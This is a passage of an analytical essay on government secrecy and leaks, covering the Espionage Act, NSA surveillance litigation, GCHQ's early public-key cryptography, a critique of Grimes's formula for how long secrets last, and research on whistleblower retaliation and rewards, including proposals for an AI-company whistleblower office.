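Snowden has said he would return to face trial if he could tell a jury why he leaked the documents. He almost certainly could not do so under the Espionage Act. Its main provision makes it a crime to wilfully give information "relating to the national defense" to a person not entitled to receive it. For information that is not in a document, the person giving it must also have reason to believe that it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. The provision makes no exception for people who did not want to cause harm, or for disclosures that did more good than harm. Snowden is also charged under a separate, stricter section on communications intelligence.

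Since motive is not part of the crime, judges generally treat evidence about it as irrelevant and keep it from the jury. The leading case concerned Samuel Morison, a naval analyst who gave satellite photographs of a Soviet shipyard to a British defence magazine. In 1988 an appeals court upheld his conviction and rejected the argument that the Act covers only spies. Daniel Ellsberg had met the same obstacle in 1973. His lawyer asked him in court why he had copied the study of the Vietnam War, and the judge would not let him answer. (The judge later threw out the case because of government misconduct, so no jury gave a verdict.)

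There are real reasons for leaving the defence out. Each of the several million people with security clearances would be free to gamble that a jury would later agree with them, and the government might have to reveal more secrets in court to prove that the first disclosure did harm. But a defence need not be that loose. Canada's secrecy law has allowed one since 2001, in which the court weighs the public interest in disclosure against the interest in secrecy. The accused must normally have reported the matter internally first and received no adequate response. A rule like that would give officials a reason to make the internal channel work, because a complaint they ignored could become someone's defence. Members of Congress have proposed amendments to the American law, but none has passed. (Employees of a private AI company are mostly in a different position, since the Act protects national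 defence information and not trade secrets.)

### What courts and Congress did

For years, secrecy protected the programmes from the courts. In 2006 a federal judge ruled the warrantless interception unconstitutional, but an appeals court set the ruling aside because the plaintiffs, who included journalists and lawyers, could not prove that the NSA had listened to them. In February 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a later law by five votes to four, partly because it considered the plaintiffs' fears speculative. Snowden's first document, published less than four months later, gave Verizon customers evidence they could present in court.

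The lawsuit against AT&T failed despite Klein's evidence. In 2008 Congress gave telephone companies retroactive immunity for helping with the surveillance after 2001. Forrestal had failed to secure such immunity for the telegraph companies sixty years earlier. The same law legalised much of the warrantless interception, under yearly supervision by the surveillance court.

The telephone records programme ended soon after it was exposed. In January 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it had found no counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection the next month. Another appeals court held in 2020 that it had been unlawful. The interception of foreigners' communications through American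 companies continued. The privacy board found it valuable and largely lawful, and Congress renewed it in 2018 and 2024.

This evidence supports Snowden on the telephone records programme, where judges who heard both sides disagreed with those who had approved it in secret. But it does not support a general claim that what he exposed was illegal.

### The cipher that GCHQ kept to itself

Crypto AG's business declined partly because strong encryption became available to everyone. Much of that encryption relies on an idea that a British intelligence agency discovered first and kept secret.

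Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key beforehand, by courier or in person. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, showed in an internal report that in principle they did not need to. The recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one secret for unlocking them. Ellis had no practical way of doing this, but Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found one in 1973.

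Cocks's method depends on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but extremely hard to recover from their product. The recipient picks primes p and q and publishes only their product, n. To encipher a number m, the sender raises it to the power n, divides by n and sends the remainder. The recipient, who knows the primes, can find a number d such that nd leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). The recipient then raises the enciphered number to the power d and divides by n, and the remainder is m.

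If the primes are p = 3 and q = 11, which are far too small to be secure, n is 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 20. The secret number d is 17, because 33 × 17 = 561, which is one more than a multiple of 20. To send the number 2, the sender divides 2³³ by 33 and sends the remainder, 8. The recipient divides 8¹⁷ by 33 and gets a remainder of 2. An eavesdropper who sees 33 and 8 would first have to split 33 into its primes, which is trivial here but not when n has hundreds of digits.

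In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, a colleague of Cocks, found a different way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ told the NSA about the work but made little use of it, because computers at the time were slow and the agency was cautious about an untested idea.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University knew nothing of this. In 1976 they published the general principle and the method Williamson had found. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology discovered a slightly more general version of Cocks's cipher, now called RSA. That year an NSA employee wrote to an engineering association to warn that publishing such work might break weapons export laws. Bobby Ray Inman, the agency's director, later persuaded some researchers to submit papers for voluntary review, but by then the main ideas were in print.

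GCHQ had been ahead of outside researchers by about six years on the principle, four on the cipher and two on the key exchange. It acknowledged the work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. The mathematics had not been leaked by an insider or found by an inspector. Other people had solved the same problem themselves, which guards and secrecy oaths could not prevent. By 1997, web browsers were already using the method to protect credit card numbers.

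## Estimating how long a secret lasts

SHAMROCK stayed secret for almost thirty years, but few people knew enough to expose it. The Manhattan Project had more than 125,000 workers at its peak and had to stay secret for only three years. Comparing them requires a way to combine the number of people who know a secret with the time they have to keep it.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for estimating how long a secret lasts. He wanted to refute conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, by showing that the many people involved could not all have kept quiet. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, rejects this argument but calls Grimes's paper perhaps the best case for it.

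### The formula

An informed insider with leak rate p has a probability 1 − p of keeping the secret for a year. If N people know the secret and act independently, the probability that they all keep it for a year is (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one of them exposes it is

f = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes then treats exposure as a Poisson process, the standard model for rare, independent events that arrive at a steady average rate. If f is the yearly rate, the probability that the secret has come out by year t is

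L = 1 − exp(−ft)

where exp(−ft) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −ft.

Because p is difficult to find, Grimes estimated it by working backwards from three secrets that insiders exposed: PRISM, the NSA programme that Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated until Peter Buxtun exposed it; and the FBI's unsound forensic evidence, which Frederic Whitehurst exposed. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. Setting L to one half gives f, and f and N together give p.

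| Secret | People counted | Years | p, in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 (all NSA staff) | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 (present-day Public Health Service officers) | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 (present-day forensic staff) | 6 | 245 |

PRISM and Tuskegee give almost the same p because they happen to have similar totals of person-years, 180,000 and 167,500. With numbers like these, p is close to 0.69 divided by N times t, the number of person-years of silence before the exposure. The FBI case has only 3,000 person-years, so its p is about sixty times higher.

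Grimes used the lowest value, to favour the conspirators. Even so, a conspiracy of 411,000 people, NASA's workforce in 1965, would have a 95 per cent chance of exposure within 3.7 years. A conspiracy of 22,000 people, the staff of two public health agencies, would take about 35 years to reach the same chance.

His own figures do not support his further claim that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable". At his lowest p, a secret known to 1,000 people would have an even chance of lasting 170 years. His threshold of about 1,000 comes from a much stricter test, the largest number of people who can keep a secret for ten years with no more than a 5 per cent chance of exposure.

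### Two mistakes in the mathematics

If a conspiracy was a single event, the number of people who know the secret falls as they die, because nobody replaces them. Grimes handled this by putting the current value of N into the formula for L. Three days after publication, nmrqip (2016) pointed out in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that this could not be right, because it made L fall as people died. L is the probability that the secret has already come out, so it cannot fall over time. In one of Grimes's examples, 5,000 people initially know a secret and half of those remaining die or leave every ten years. L rises to 12 per cent after 14 years and then declines.

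Grimes accepted the point the same morning. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, published that March, adds up the changing rate over the whole period instead of multiplying its latest value by t:

L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ f(s) ds)

With this version, L in the example climbs to about 30 per cent and stays there. The paper originally stated that a single-event conspiracy passes a 5 per cent chance of exposure at around 650 people, but the corrected figure is 1,328 people over ten years. The main results did not change because they assumed a constant N.

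Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, complains that even the corrected model is only a standard probability curve with improbable assumptions. Chris Bauch, the handling editor of the paper Robbins criticizes, defended it in the discussion that nmrqip had started. He argued that applying old mathematics to a new subject is legitimate, and that three estimates of p were better than none. He is right about the mathematics, but the value of three estimates depends on how good they are.

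The correction left a second mistake in place. The formula for L uses f as a rate, but f is the probability of at least one exposure in a year, so it cannot exceed 1. A rate can, as when a shop averages five customers an hour. Because of this cap, the formula gives even the largest group at most a 63 per cent chance of exposure in its first year, and no group reaches 95 per cent in less than three years. This is why Grimes's four largest conspiracies, with between 405,000 and 736,000 members, all reach 95 per cent after 3.15 to 3.70 years.

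A consistent version is simpler. If each person keeps quiet with probability 1 − p each year, the probability that all N do so for t years is (1 − p)^(Nt), and therefore

L = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

For 1,000 people over three years at the lowest p, both versions give a 1.2 per cent chance of exposure. Grimes counts 714,000 drug company employees in a supposed conspiracy to suppress a cancer cure. For that group, the time to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure falls from 3.17 years to about one.

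The cap also makes the answer depend on the unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used a weekly leak rate where the earlier paper had used a yearly one. He found that a secret shared by 886,640 drug company employees would have a 95 per cent chance of exposure within 45 weeks. The yearly formula gives about 3.1 years for the same number of people. Few real secrets are known to nearly that many people, so this mistake usually matters much less than the choice of N and p.

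### Who counts as knowing

Consider a project the size of the Manhattan Project, with 130,000 people and three years to keep the secret. At the lowest p, f is 0.41 and the chance of exposure is about 71 per cent. If only 1,000 of those people know what they are building, which is close to Wellerstein's guess for the bomb, f is 0.004 and the chance is about 1.2 per cent. (Grimes did not work out either figure. They are arithmetic with his formula, as are the other results here that have no named source.)

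On these numbers, compartmentalisation cuts the risk nearly sixtyfold. But the 1.2 per cent is almost certainly too low, because Grimes found that p by assuming that all 30,000 NSA staff knew about PRISM. As Robbins points out, this includes everyone from the director to the janitor, when the real number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, p would be 409 in a million. The chance of exposure for 1,000 informed insiders over three years would then be about 63 per cent. (The count of 30,000 also leaves out Snowden, who was a contractor.)

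A leak rate has to be applied to the same kind of headcount it was estimated from, whether that is all employees or only informed insiders. Grimes counted whole workforces both when he estimated p and when he tested the conspiracy theories. He said this favoured the conspirators, since a larger N lowers the estimate of p, but in the tests a larger N makes exposure more likely. The two effects roughly cancel if the informed share of staff is about the same in both sets of cases, but nobody knows whether it is.

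In the FBI case, the choices of whom to count and when the secret began can alone change p by a factor of about 200. Only 28 analysts did the hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal, and counting only them raises p from 245 to about 4,400 in a million. Keeping all 500 staff but dating the secret from 1932, when the laboratory opened, lowers p to 21 in a million. Grimes rejected the earlier date as unrealistic because the FBI was unlikely to have known of the problems then, which seems reasonable.

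Grimes and Hagen also disagree about Tuskegee. Grimes counts from 1947, when he thinks the study became unethical because doctors were withholding penicillin, an effective treatment. Hagen answers that the doctors had deceived the men since 1932, so they kept the secret for forty years whatever one thinks of the ethics. Hagen is right, but using forty years only lowers p from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million. At the lowest p, Grimes's formula gives a secret that supposedly involved 6,700 people about one chance in three of lasting four decades, so Hagen goes too far when he takes the case as simple proof that the analysis is invalid.

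A larger problem with Tuskegee is that doctors published the results in medical journals throughout the study. They hid its nature from the patients but not from their profession, so the case is a poor guide to how long a programme can hide its existence.

Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had taken part in the wrongdoing. Hagen thinks this matters less than it seems, because they worked inside the institutions and could find out about it. N should count everyone in a position to find out, but he considers that number too vague to measure.

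In 2021 Grimes replied that the compartmentalisation objection "fails utterly" for medical and scientific conspiracies, because other scientists test published claims and would either expose a fraud or have to join it. This is fairly persuasive for claims that any laboratory can check, but less so for a suppressed cancer cure. Hagen asks why everyone at Merck, let alone at seven rival firms, would know about a drug that a few Merck scientists had found and managers had buried. A rival might discover the same drug independently, but that would not be a leak. Grimes's reply does not help with state or company secrets either, because outsiders usually have no published results to test. For such cases he had already accepted in 2016 that only people with adequate knowledge of the deception should count towards N.

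### Estimating p from three exposed secrets

All three of Grimes's cases came out, which probably makes his estimate of p too high. If nine other programmes the size of PRISM had stayed hidden over the same six years, the best estimate of p would be about a tenth of the one from PRISM alone. Grimes acknowledged the possible bias but thought his other choices more than made up for it, since even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. But Watergate is also a case that came out, so using it as evidence introduces the same bias.

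A larger sample would not necessarily help. Ross's *Can You Keep a Secret?* argues that the secrets still intact may belong to organisations that choose their members more carefully or punish leaks more harshly. If so, no number of exposed secrets would reveal those organisations' leak rate. Ross adds that an experiment could not settle the question either, because no ethics board would let researchers threaten volunteers with anything like the real consequences of talking.

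It is also arbitrary to assume that each secret had an even chance of coming out by the time it did. A secret can come out early or late by chance, and a single exposure does not show which happened. Even if exactly 30,000 people had known about PRISM for exactly six years, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for p would run from about 0.14 to 20 in a million.

### Leaks that expose nothing

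Grimes assumed that a leak by any one person is enough to end a secret, so his p covers only leaks that end one. These are much rarer than careless talk. The Manhattan Project's own records list over 1,500 leaks among about 125,000 people over three years. That is roughly four leaks per thousand people a year, a thousand times Grimes's lowest p, but it includes leaks that did not end the secret. Robbins, who objects that Grimes's figure is too low given how common gossip is, also counts talk that does not end a secret.

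Hagen gives the NSA as an example. Mark Klein, Thomas Drake and William Binney all disclosed something about its surveillance before Snowden came forward with proof, but none of them forced the government to acknowledge the full extent of it. On this view, p depends at least as much on documents as on willingness to talk, so a company that lets many employees read its internal files will have a higher p than one that only lets them hear about the work.

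*Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) uses game theory to break a leak into stages. An insider approaches a reporter, who trusts the insider with some probability. The leak fails if the reporter doesn't trust the insider or if someone powerful can coerce the reporter. The outside world may then side with the reporter, side with whoever is trying to identify the source, or stay neutral, and the source's protection may or may not hold. The insider considers all this beforehand and leaks only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected loss. So an organisation can lower p by making reporters doubt its employees or by making sources easier to identify, even if the employees object to the work as much as before.

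The formula also assumes that people act independently, and Ross gives two reasons why they don't. Someone who has kept a secret for years is likely to go on keeping it, and senior members can threaten junior ones into silence. Leaks can also encourage other leaks, as when Klein came forward after reading about the warrantless surveillance in the newspapers. If silence and talking both spread, more secrets will last for decades, and more will come out quickly, than the formula predicts from an average p.

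The value of p can also change over time. Workers who keep quiet during a war may be more willing to talk once it ends, and some secrets matter less as they age. Grimes included an equation that allows for this, but he had no data to put into it.

Finally, the formula leaves out discovery by outsiders. Grimes points out that including it would only make exposure more likely, so the omission is fine for his purpose. For a small secret, though, outside discovery may be most of the risk. At the lowest p, 300 informed insiders have a 0.12 per cent chance of exposing a secret in any one year. If outsiders had even a 5 per cent chance each year of spotting a building or repeating a discovery, leaks would add little to the total risk. GCHQ's cipher came out because other people invented it, and nobody could have predicted that by estimating how discreet its mathematicians were.

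### Ranking secrets and predicting exposure

The formula is most useful for comparing versions of the same programme. For groups of up to a few thousand, the risk depends on N multiplied by t. Grimes calculated that, to keep the chance of exposure to 5 per cent or less, a group could have at most 2,531 people for a five-year secret, 1,257 for ten years and 251 for fifty, which is about 12,500 person-years in each case. Halving the number of informed insiders therefore reduces the risk about as much as halving the time. This holds for any fixed p, so a manager can use it without knowing how discreet the staff are.

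The formula gives too wide a range to predict when a particular secret will come out. The chance that a secret known to 300 insiders will be exposed within three years is about 0.4 per cent at Grimes's lowest p and 19 per cent at his highest. Ross calculates that at the lowest p, a secret shared by 100 people would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. At the highest p it would take about 124 years. The true range is probably wider, because Grimes's values of p come from only three cases with doubtful headcounts.

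The weapons programmes offer a rough check on the formula. If whole workforces are counted, as Grimes did, the lowest p gives an 86 per cent chance that Biopreparat, with about 35,000 staff, would be exposed in the fifteen years before Pasechnik defected. For Dimona, which had 2,700 employees, it gives a 21 per cent chance that one of them would expose the separation plant between its completion in 1965 and 1986, when Vanunu did so. Both outcomes fit the formula, but almost any others would too, because a few cases cannot refute probabilities like these.

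Comparing organisations by size alone is also risky. Over three years, 3,000 informed insiders have a 3.6 per cent chance of exposing a secret at the lowest p, while 300 have a 19 per cent chance at the highest. A small company whose staff can resign and talk to reporters may therefore be more likely to lose a secret than a large agency whose staff expect to be jailed for leaking.

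## What usually happens to whistleblowers

Grimes estimated the leak rate from disclosures by three people. Two of them, Peter Buxtun and Frederic Whitehurst, had first spent years raising their concerns inside the government. Buxtun lost very little by speaking out. Whitehurst lost his job at the FBI but left with more than $1 million.

### Peter Buxtun and the Tuskegee study

Buxtun joined the US Public Health Service in 1965 to trace people with syphilis in San Francisco. In the coffee room he overheard a colleague talking about a patient in Alabama who had gone insane from the disease. A doctor had given the man penicillin, which upset officials at the Service because the man was a subject in the Tuskegee study and they wanted him left untreated. The study had followed nearly 400 black men with syphilis since 1932, and about 200 healthy men for comparison.

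Buxtun telephoned the government's disease control centre to ask for everything it had on the Tuskegee study, and it posted him about ten reports. He compared the study with Nazi doctors' experiments and told his boss he would send the comparison to headquarters. According to The American Scholar's *Tuskegee Truth Teller*, the boss said he had a wife and children, and asked Buxtun to forget his name when they came to fire Buxtun.

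In November 1966 Buxtun wrote to William Brown, the head of the venereal disease section, to ask whether the men knew what the study was. Brown drafted a reply that called them volunteers who were free to leave, but apparently never sent it. The following March he summoned Buxtun to Atlanta, where John Cutler, a senior official deeply involved in the study, shouted at him. Buxtun answered by reading aloud an admission in one of Cutler's own reports that the men would not have taken part without the offer of burial expenses. Buxtun wrote to Brown again in November 1968 to warn that an all-black study was "political dynamite". Brown didn't reply, but in the spring of 1969 he convened a panel of outside experts, who decided against stopping the study.

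Buxtun had left for law school by the early 1970s, but he kept telling journalists about Tuskegee. One of them brushed him off. In 1972 he showed his documents to Edith Lederer, a friend who had just started at the Associated Press, and she passed them to a more experienced colleague, Jean Heller. Heller's article appeared on 25 July. Stobbe (2024), in *Tuskegee syphilis study whistleblower dies at age 86*, reports that the study ended about four months later and that a class-action lawsuit led to a $10 million settlement.

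Nobody dismissed or prosecuted Buxtun, although he had expected to need another job. When someone asked him in 2018 where he had found the strength, he said, "It wasn't strength. It was stupidity." He was in an unusually good position to object, because he was not a doctor and did not want a career in public health, and his bosses in San Francisco had no part in the study. A few others had protested over the years, including a physician at the University of Michigan and an epidemiologist inside the Public Health Service, but none kept at it as long.

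### Frederic Whitehurst and the FBI laboratory

Whitehurst, a chemist, joined the FBI Laboratory in 1986 and trained under Terry Rudolph, its senior examiner of explosives residue. He soon complained to managers that Rudolph was sloppy and careless about contamination. *Background to the OIG Investigation*, by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, describes what happened to these complaints over the next nine years.

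In 1989 Whitehurst went to San Francisco to testify in the trial of a man accused of smuggling explosives. When he learned that the prosecutor would not call him, he told the defence's expert that Rudolph might have contaminated the evidence. He then reported himself to the laboratory's director. In November 1990 the FBI suspended him for a week without pay and put him on six months' probation.

Rudolph fared better than Whitehurst. After the prosecutor complained in writing to the laboratory about Rudolph's work, a manager checked 95 of his files and reported no technical errors. Whitehurst complained again, and a second manager reviewed 200 files and found that 57 did not contain enough to support Rudolph's conclusions. In 1992 the laboratory's director admonished Rudolph orally and gave him a $500 bonus at the same meeting.

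Whitehurst next objected to how colleagues had analysed evidence from the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. That year the FBI sent him for a psychiatric evaluation, and in 1994 it moved him from explosives to paints. In August 1995 he repeated his criticisms in court as a defence witness, and then on television. In September the Justice Department announced that its inspector general was investigating. When the draft report arrived in January 1997, the FBI placed Whitehurst on paid leave. The Washington Times' *Freeh misled Congress, IG says* (1997) reports an acknowledgement that the draft had not recommended suspending him.

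The final report, by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, satisfied neither side. The office rejected most of Whitehurst's hundreds of allegations, including all those of perjury and fabricated evidence, but upheld some important ones. David Williams, an examiner, had told the World Trade Center jury that the bomb contained about 1,200 pounds of the explosive urea nitrate. Chemists had found no residue that identified the explosive, and Williams later conceded that, judging by the crime scene, it "could have been anything". The office recommended moving Williams and several others out of their jobs. It also said that Whitehurst lacked the judgement and common sense that a forensic examiner needs.

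It is still debatable whether the FBI retaliated against Whitehurst. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *The FBI Laboratory* (1997) found no retaliatory motive for the 1990 suspension. Laboratory managers had asked for no more than an oral reprimand, and the official who recommended the suspension said he had never heard of Whitehurst or Rudolph before. This is fairly good evidence about motive, but colleagues may have cared more about which man lost a week's pay and which got the bonus. The investigators could not determine whether the psychiatric referral was retaliatory, because Whitehurst would not sign a medical release, and they did not examine the 1997 leave.

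In February 1998 the FBI agreed to pay Whitehurst $1.165 million. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Settles With Ex-Crime Lab Supervisor* reports that he got back his badge and gun and resigned the next day. A month later the Justice Department added $300,000 to settle his claim that it had spread false information to discredit him, according to the newspaper's *Justice Dept. to Pay Settlement to FBI Whistle-Blower Whitehurst*. Senator Charles Grassley declared him vindicated and, in his office's *Regarding the FBI and Dr. Frederic Whitehurst*, accused both the FBI and the inspector general of attacking Whitehurst unfairly. The settlements don't prove that the FBI retaliated, since an employer may pay simply to end a lawsuit.

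The laboratory brought in outside reviewers and sought accreditation, but the people its bad evidence had helped convict waited much longer for their cases to be reviewed. In 2014 the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reported that a task force had spent eight years reviewing cases handled by 13 criticised examiners but had left many out. One state executed a man four days after the 1997 report came out, before the task force had looked at his case. A scientist who later examined the case found that the laboratory's analysis could not be supported. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Inspector General's Report Faults FBI Review of Death Penalty Cases* notes that the FBI took almost five years to identify the 64 death row prisoners whose cases involved those examiners.

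### Thirty well-known cases

Estimating how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation means making a judgement like the one about Whitehurst for every person in the sample. Beri and Baker did this for 30 people in their March 2026 study. They drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. They used only cases from 1970 onwards, and their sample runs from 1978 to 2020 and covers 15 industries. For each case they spent 90 minutes to three hours reading interviews and press reports, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the reports and the motives.

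| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Was an employee of the organisation | At least 90% |
| Made the first report internally | 50% |
| Made the last report externally | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Suffered harassment | 27–37% |
| Lost the job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
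| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |

Most of the results are ranges because the sources sometimes lacked the answer. Beri and Baker knew that 15 of the 30 people had a postgraduate degree but could not find out about another five. The share is therefore between 50 per cent, if none of those five had one, and 67 per cent, if all of them did. Similarly, between 17 and 20 people suffered retaliation.

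These ranges allow for missing information but not for chance. Another random draw of 30 names from the same lists would have given somewhat different numbers. Adding a 95 per cent confidence interval at each end widens the range for retaliation from 57–67 per cent to roughly 40–80 per cent. (The wider range is calculated from the paper's counts and does not appear in the paper.) The study is good evidence that retaliation against well-known whistleblowers is common, but it can't show whether half of them or three quarters experience it.

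At least two thirds of the employees in the sample made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and at least 77 per cent reported while they still worked for the organisation. About four in five were mid-level staff or executives. Only four people in the sample sought anonymity, among them Thomas Tamm, the lawyer who told the *New York Times* about warrantless surveillance. Two of the four, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later identified.

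At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, though this includes anyone who was even partly moved by conscience. Beri and Baker expected readers to doubt the figure, since whistleblowers have an incentive to claim a moral motive, and they compared several people's accounts of each case before recording one. At least a third also had a grudge, and money played some part for 27 per cent.

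### Fraud, medicines and ordinary workplaces

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all 216 reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to identify who had brought each one to light. An earlier version of the paper (2007) credited employees with exposing 19 per cent of cases, industry regulators 16 per cent and the media 14 per cent. Before a 2002 law tightened corporate oversight, people whose job was to find fraud had discovered only 35 per cent of the cases.

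The paper is best known for finding that 82 per cent of the named employees "alleged" that they had lost their jobs, resigned under duress or had their duties significantly changed, in the original wording quoted by Fulcrum Inquiry (2007). People often overstate this. The American Scholar, for example, presents the allegations as fact, saying that employers fired, forced out or otherwise punished more than 82 per cent of the named employees. Some of the claims may have been as disputed as Whitehurst's. The percentage also covers only the employees whose names were known, a small part of the 216 cases.

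In 2010, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello published a study of 26 people who had exposed fraud by drug companies. All had brought *qui tam* lawsuits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps a share of the money recovered, in these cases 15 to 25 per cent. Investigators asked some of them to smuggle out files or wear a hidden microphone to meetings, but still treated them as possible accomplices. Half reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. According to The American Scholar, more than 30 per cent were financially ruined. Many of the 26 eventually received millions of dollars, but few thought it had been worth it.

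A survey of ordinary workers found a much lower rate of retaliation. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, as summarised by the CFA Institute, 45 per cent of American workers said they had seen wrongdoing, and 65 per cent of those had reported it. Of those who reported it, 22 per cent said they had experienced retaliation. Of those who kept quiet, 46 per cent gave fear of retaliation as a reason. So out of every 100 workers, about 29 reported wrongdoing and 6 of them said they had experienced retaliation, while another 7 kept silent at least partly out of fear.

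The gap between 22 per cent and 82 per cent probably has more to do with what people were reporting, and to whom, than with how honest employers are. The survey includes employees who tell a manager about a colleague's false expenses, which most managers have no reason to punish. Someone who exposes a fraud by the company's leaders threatens the people who decide on promotions and dismissals. The higher figures are probably the better guide for an insider thinking of exposing a large secret programme, even though they come from worse samples.

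### Who is missing from the studies

Beri and Baker's sample of well-known whistleblowers probably overstates the retaliation rate, because an engineer who loses her job makes a better news story than one whose manager thanks her. One of their two lists also comes from an organisation that people tend to approach when they are in trouble. The sample certainly understates the share who sought anonymity, since an anonymous source is less likely to end up on a list of notable people. Fame may also reduce retaliation, though by a smaller amount, because, as Beri and Baker point out, a public name can protect someone by making retaliation easier to notice.

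The sample also contains only people whose reports had some effect, which could bias the retaliation rate in either direction. It leaves out employees whose managers quietly fixed the problem, which makes retaliation look more common than it is. But it also leaves out people whose employers drove them out before anyone else heard the complaint, which makes retaliation look rarer. The sample more clearly exaggerates how many people end up reporting outside their organisation, because a case never becomes famous if a manager fixes the problem. Beri and Baker reply that a British study with no bias towards famous cases also found people moving towards external channels. That finding supports the direction of the change, but not the figure of 83 per cent.

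All three studies of whistleblowers leave out people who never reported anything. Those who expected the worst treatment were presumably the most likely to stay silent, so the retaliation rate among people who spoke may understate what the silent ones would have faced. The omission also makes insiders look more conscientious than they are. Even if 87 per cent of whistleblowers have moral motives, most people with a conscience may still stay silent. Beri and Baker collected some information about colleagues who had kept quiet, but it was too sparse to publish.

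An experiment described by The American Scholar suggests how large the silent group may be. An actor playing a scientist asked Dutch students to help recruit their friends for a study that had already traumatised several people, then left the room while they decided. The students could object anonymously on a form to an ethics committee. When the researchers described the situation to a similar group, more than 96 per cent predicted that they would refuse, report the scientist or both. Of the students who faced it, more than three quarters wrote the recruitment message and only about one in ten reported him. Those who complied apparently deferred to a man who seemed to be in charge. Better protection would not have changed much, because the students had nothing to fear and good reason to think that the committee would listen.

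The Dutch study drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which most people gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks when a scientist told them to, but nobody continued once a second scientist objected. Some real cases fit this pattern. Four doctors at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden campaigned together against Paolo Macchiarini, a transplant surgeon whose research had contributed to patients' deaths, although the institute's leaders supported him for years. Buxtun was an exception because he had no such allies.

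### Paying for reports

If whistleblowers usually pay a price for reporting, one obvious remedy is to pay them. Stephen Kohn, the lawyer who represented Whitehurst, has campaigned for this. ProMarket quotes his warning that if detecting crime depends on "nice people having high moral values", corruption will flourish. (Lawyers who represent whistleblowers have an interest in rewards too.)

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the financial markets, runs the best-known American programme. It gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty that results from their information. Beri and Baker report that the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. They also cite a review of experiments that found that rewards make people more likely to report. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that rewards affected detection in real cases too. Employees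 who report frauds against the government can earn a share of the money recovered, while those who reported most other frauds in the period studied could not.

Critics say that rewards also attract false reports. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people. Most of the tips clearly produced no result, although these figures don't give a success rate because an award can come years after the tip. By one estimate the office has only 30 to 50 staff to sort the tips, or about 500 to 830 each. Dyck and colleagues found no increase in frivolous lawsuits where rewards were available, but bringing a lawsuit costs much more than submitting a tip.

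Beri and Baker argue that false reports weaken the law only if they succeed. A company has less reason to obey the rules if it expects to be fined anyway, but not if it trusts the regulator to throw out false reports. They are right about the company's incentives, but they leave out the time it takes to find out which allegations are false. This can be slow even with a single informant, who may be right about a laboratory but wrong about many of the people in it. Whitehurst had no reward to aim for, yet the inspector general still needed more than eighteen months and 60,000 pages of documents to separate his sound allegations from the rest, and some of his colleagues spent that time under suspicion of perjury.

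The other objection is that people who would have reported on principle may stop doing so once reporting looks like a way to get rich. Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence on this as conflicting. Kesselheim's 26 whistleblowers all stood to gain a share of the recovery, but they put integrity first among their motives, followed by justice and altruism. This suggests that the two motives can coexist, although the evidence comes from people explaining their own conduct afterwards. The 30 famous cases add little, since only four of those people used a procedure that could have paid them. The case for rewards looks fairly strong for financial fraud, and it rests much more on the SEC, the fraud cases and the experiments than on Beri and Baker's own data.

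Their ten recommendations are for a government office that would receive reports about AI companies. Two concern money. The office should pay whistleblowers a large share of any fine, perhaps more than the SEC does, because AI staff give up such high salaries. Fines should also be large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law. The reward must stay below the fine, or a company and an employee could arrange a violation, collect the reward and share the profit.

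Two more would forbid retaliation and offer witness protection to people threatened with violence. Another two would let people report anonymously, through a lawyer or an online platform, and protect their identities from hackers. The last four would provide enough staff to process the reports, publicity and training so that employees know the office exists, public endorsements to build trust in it, and a body to advise people who are unsure whether what they have seen breaks a rule. These four may matter as much as the money, because a reward is little incentive to someone who expects the office to ignore them. In at least 40 per cent of the famous cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on a report.

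A reward of this kind also depends on a fine, which requires that someone has broken the law. When Buxtun wrote his first letter, no formal federal rules protected research subjects, so a programme like the SEC's would probably have offered him nothing.

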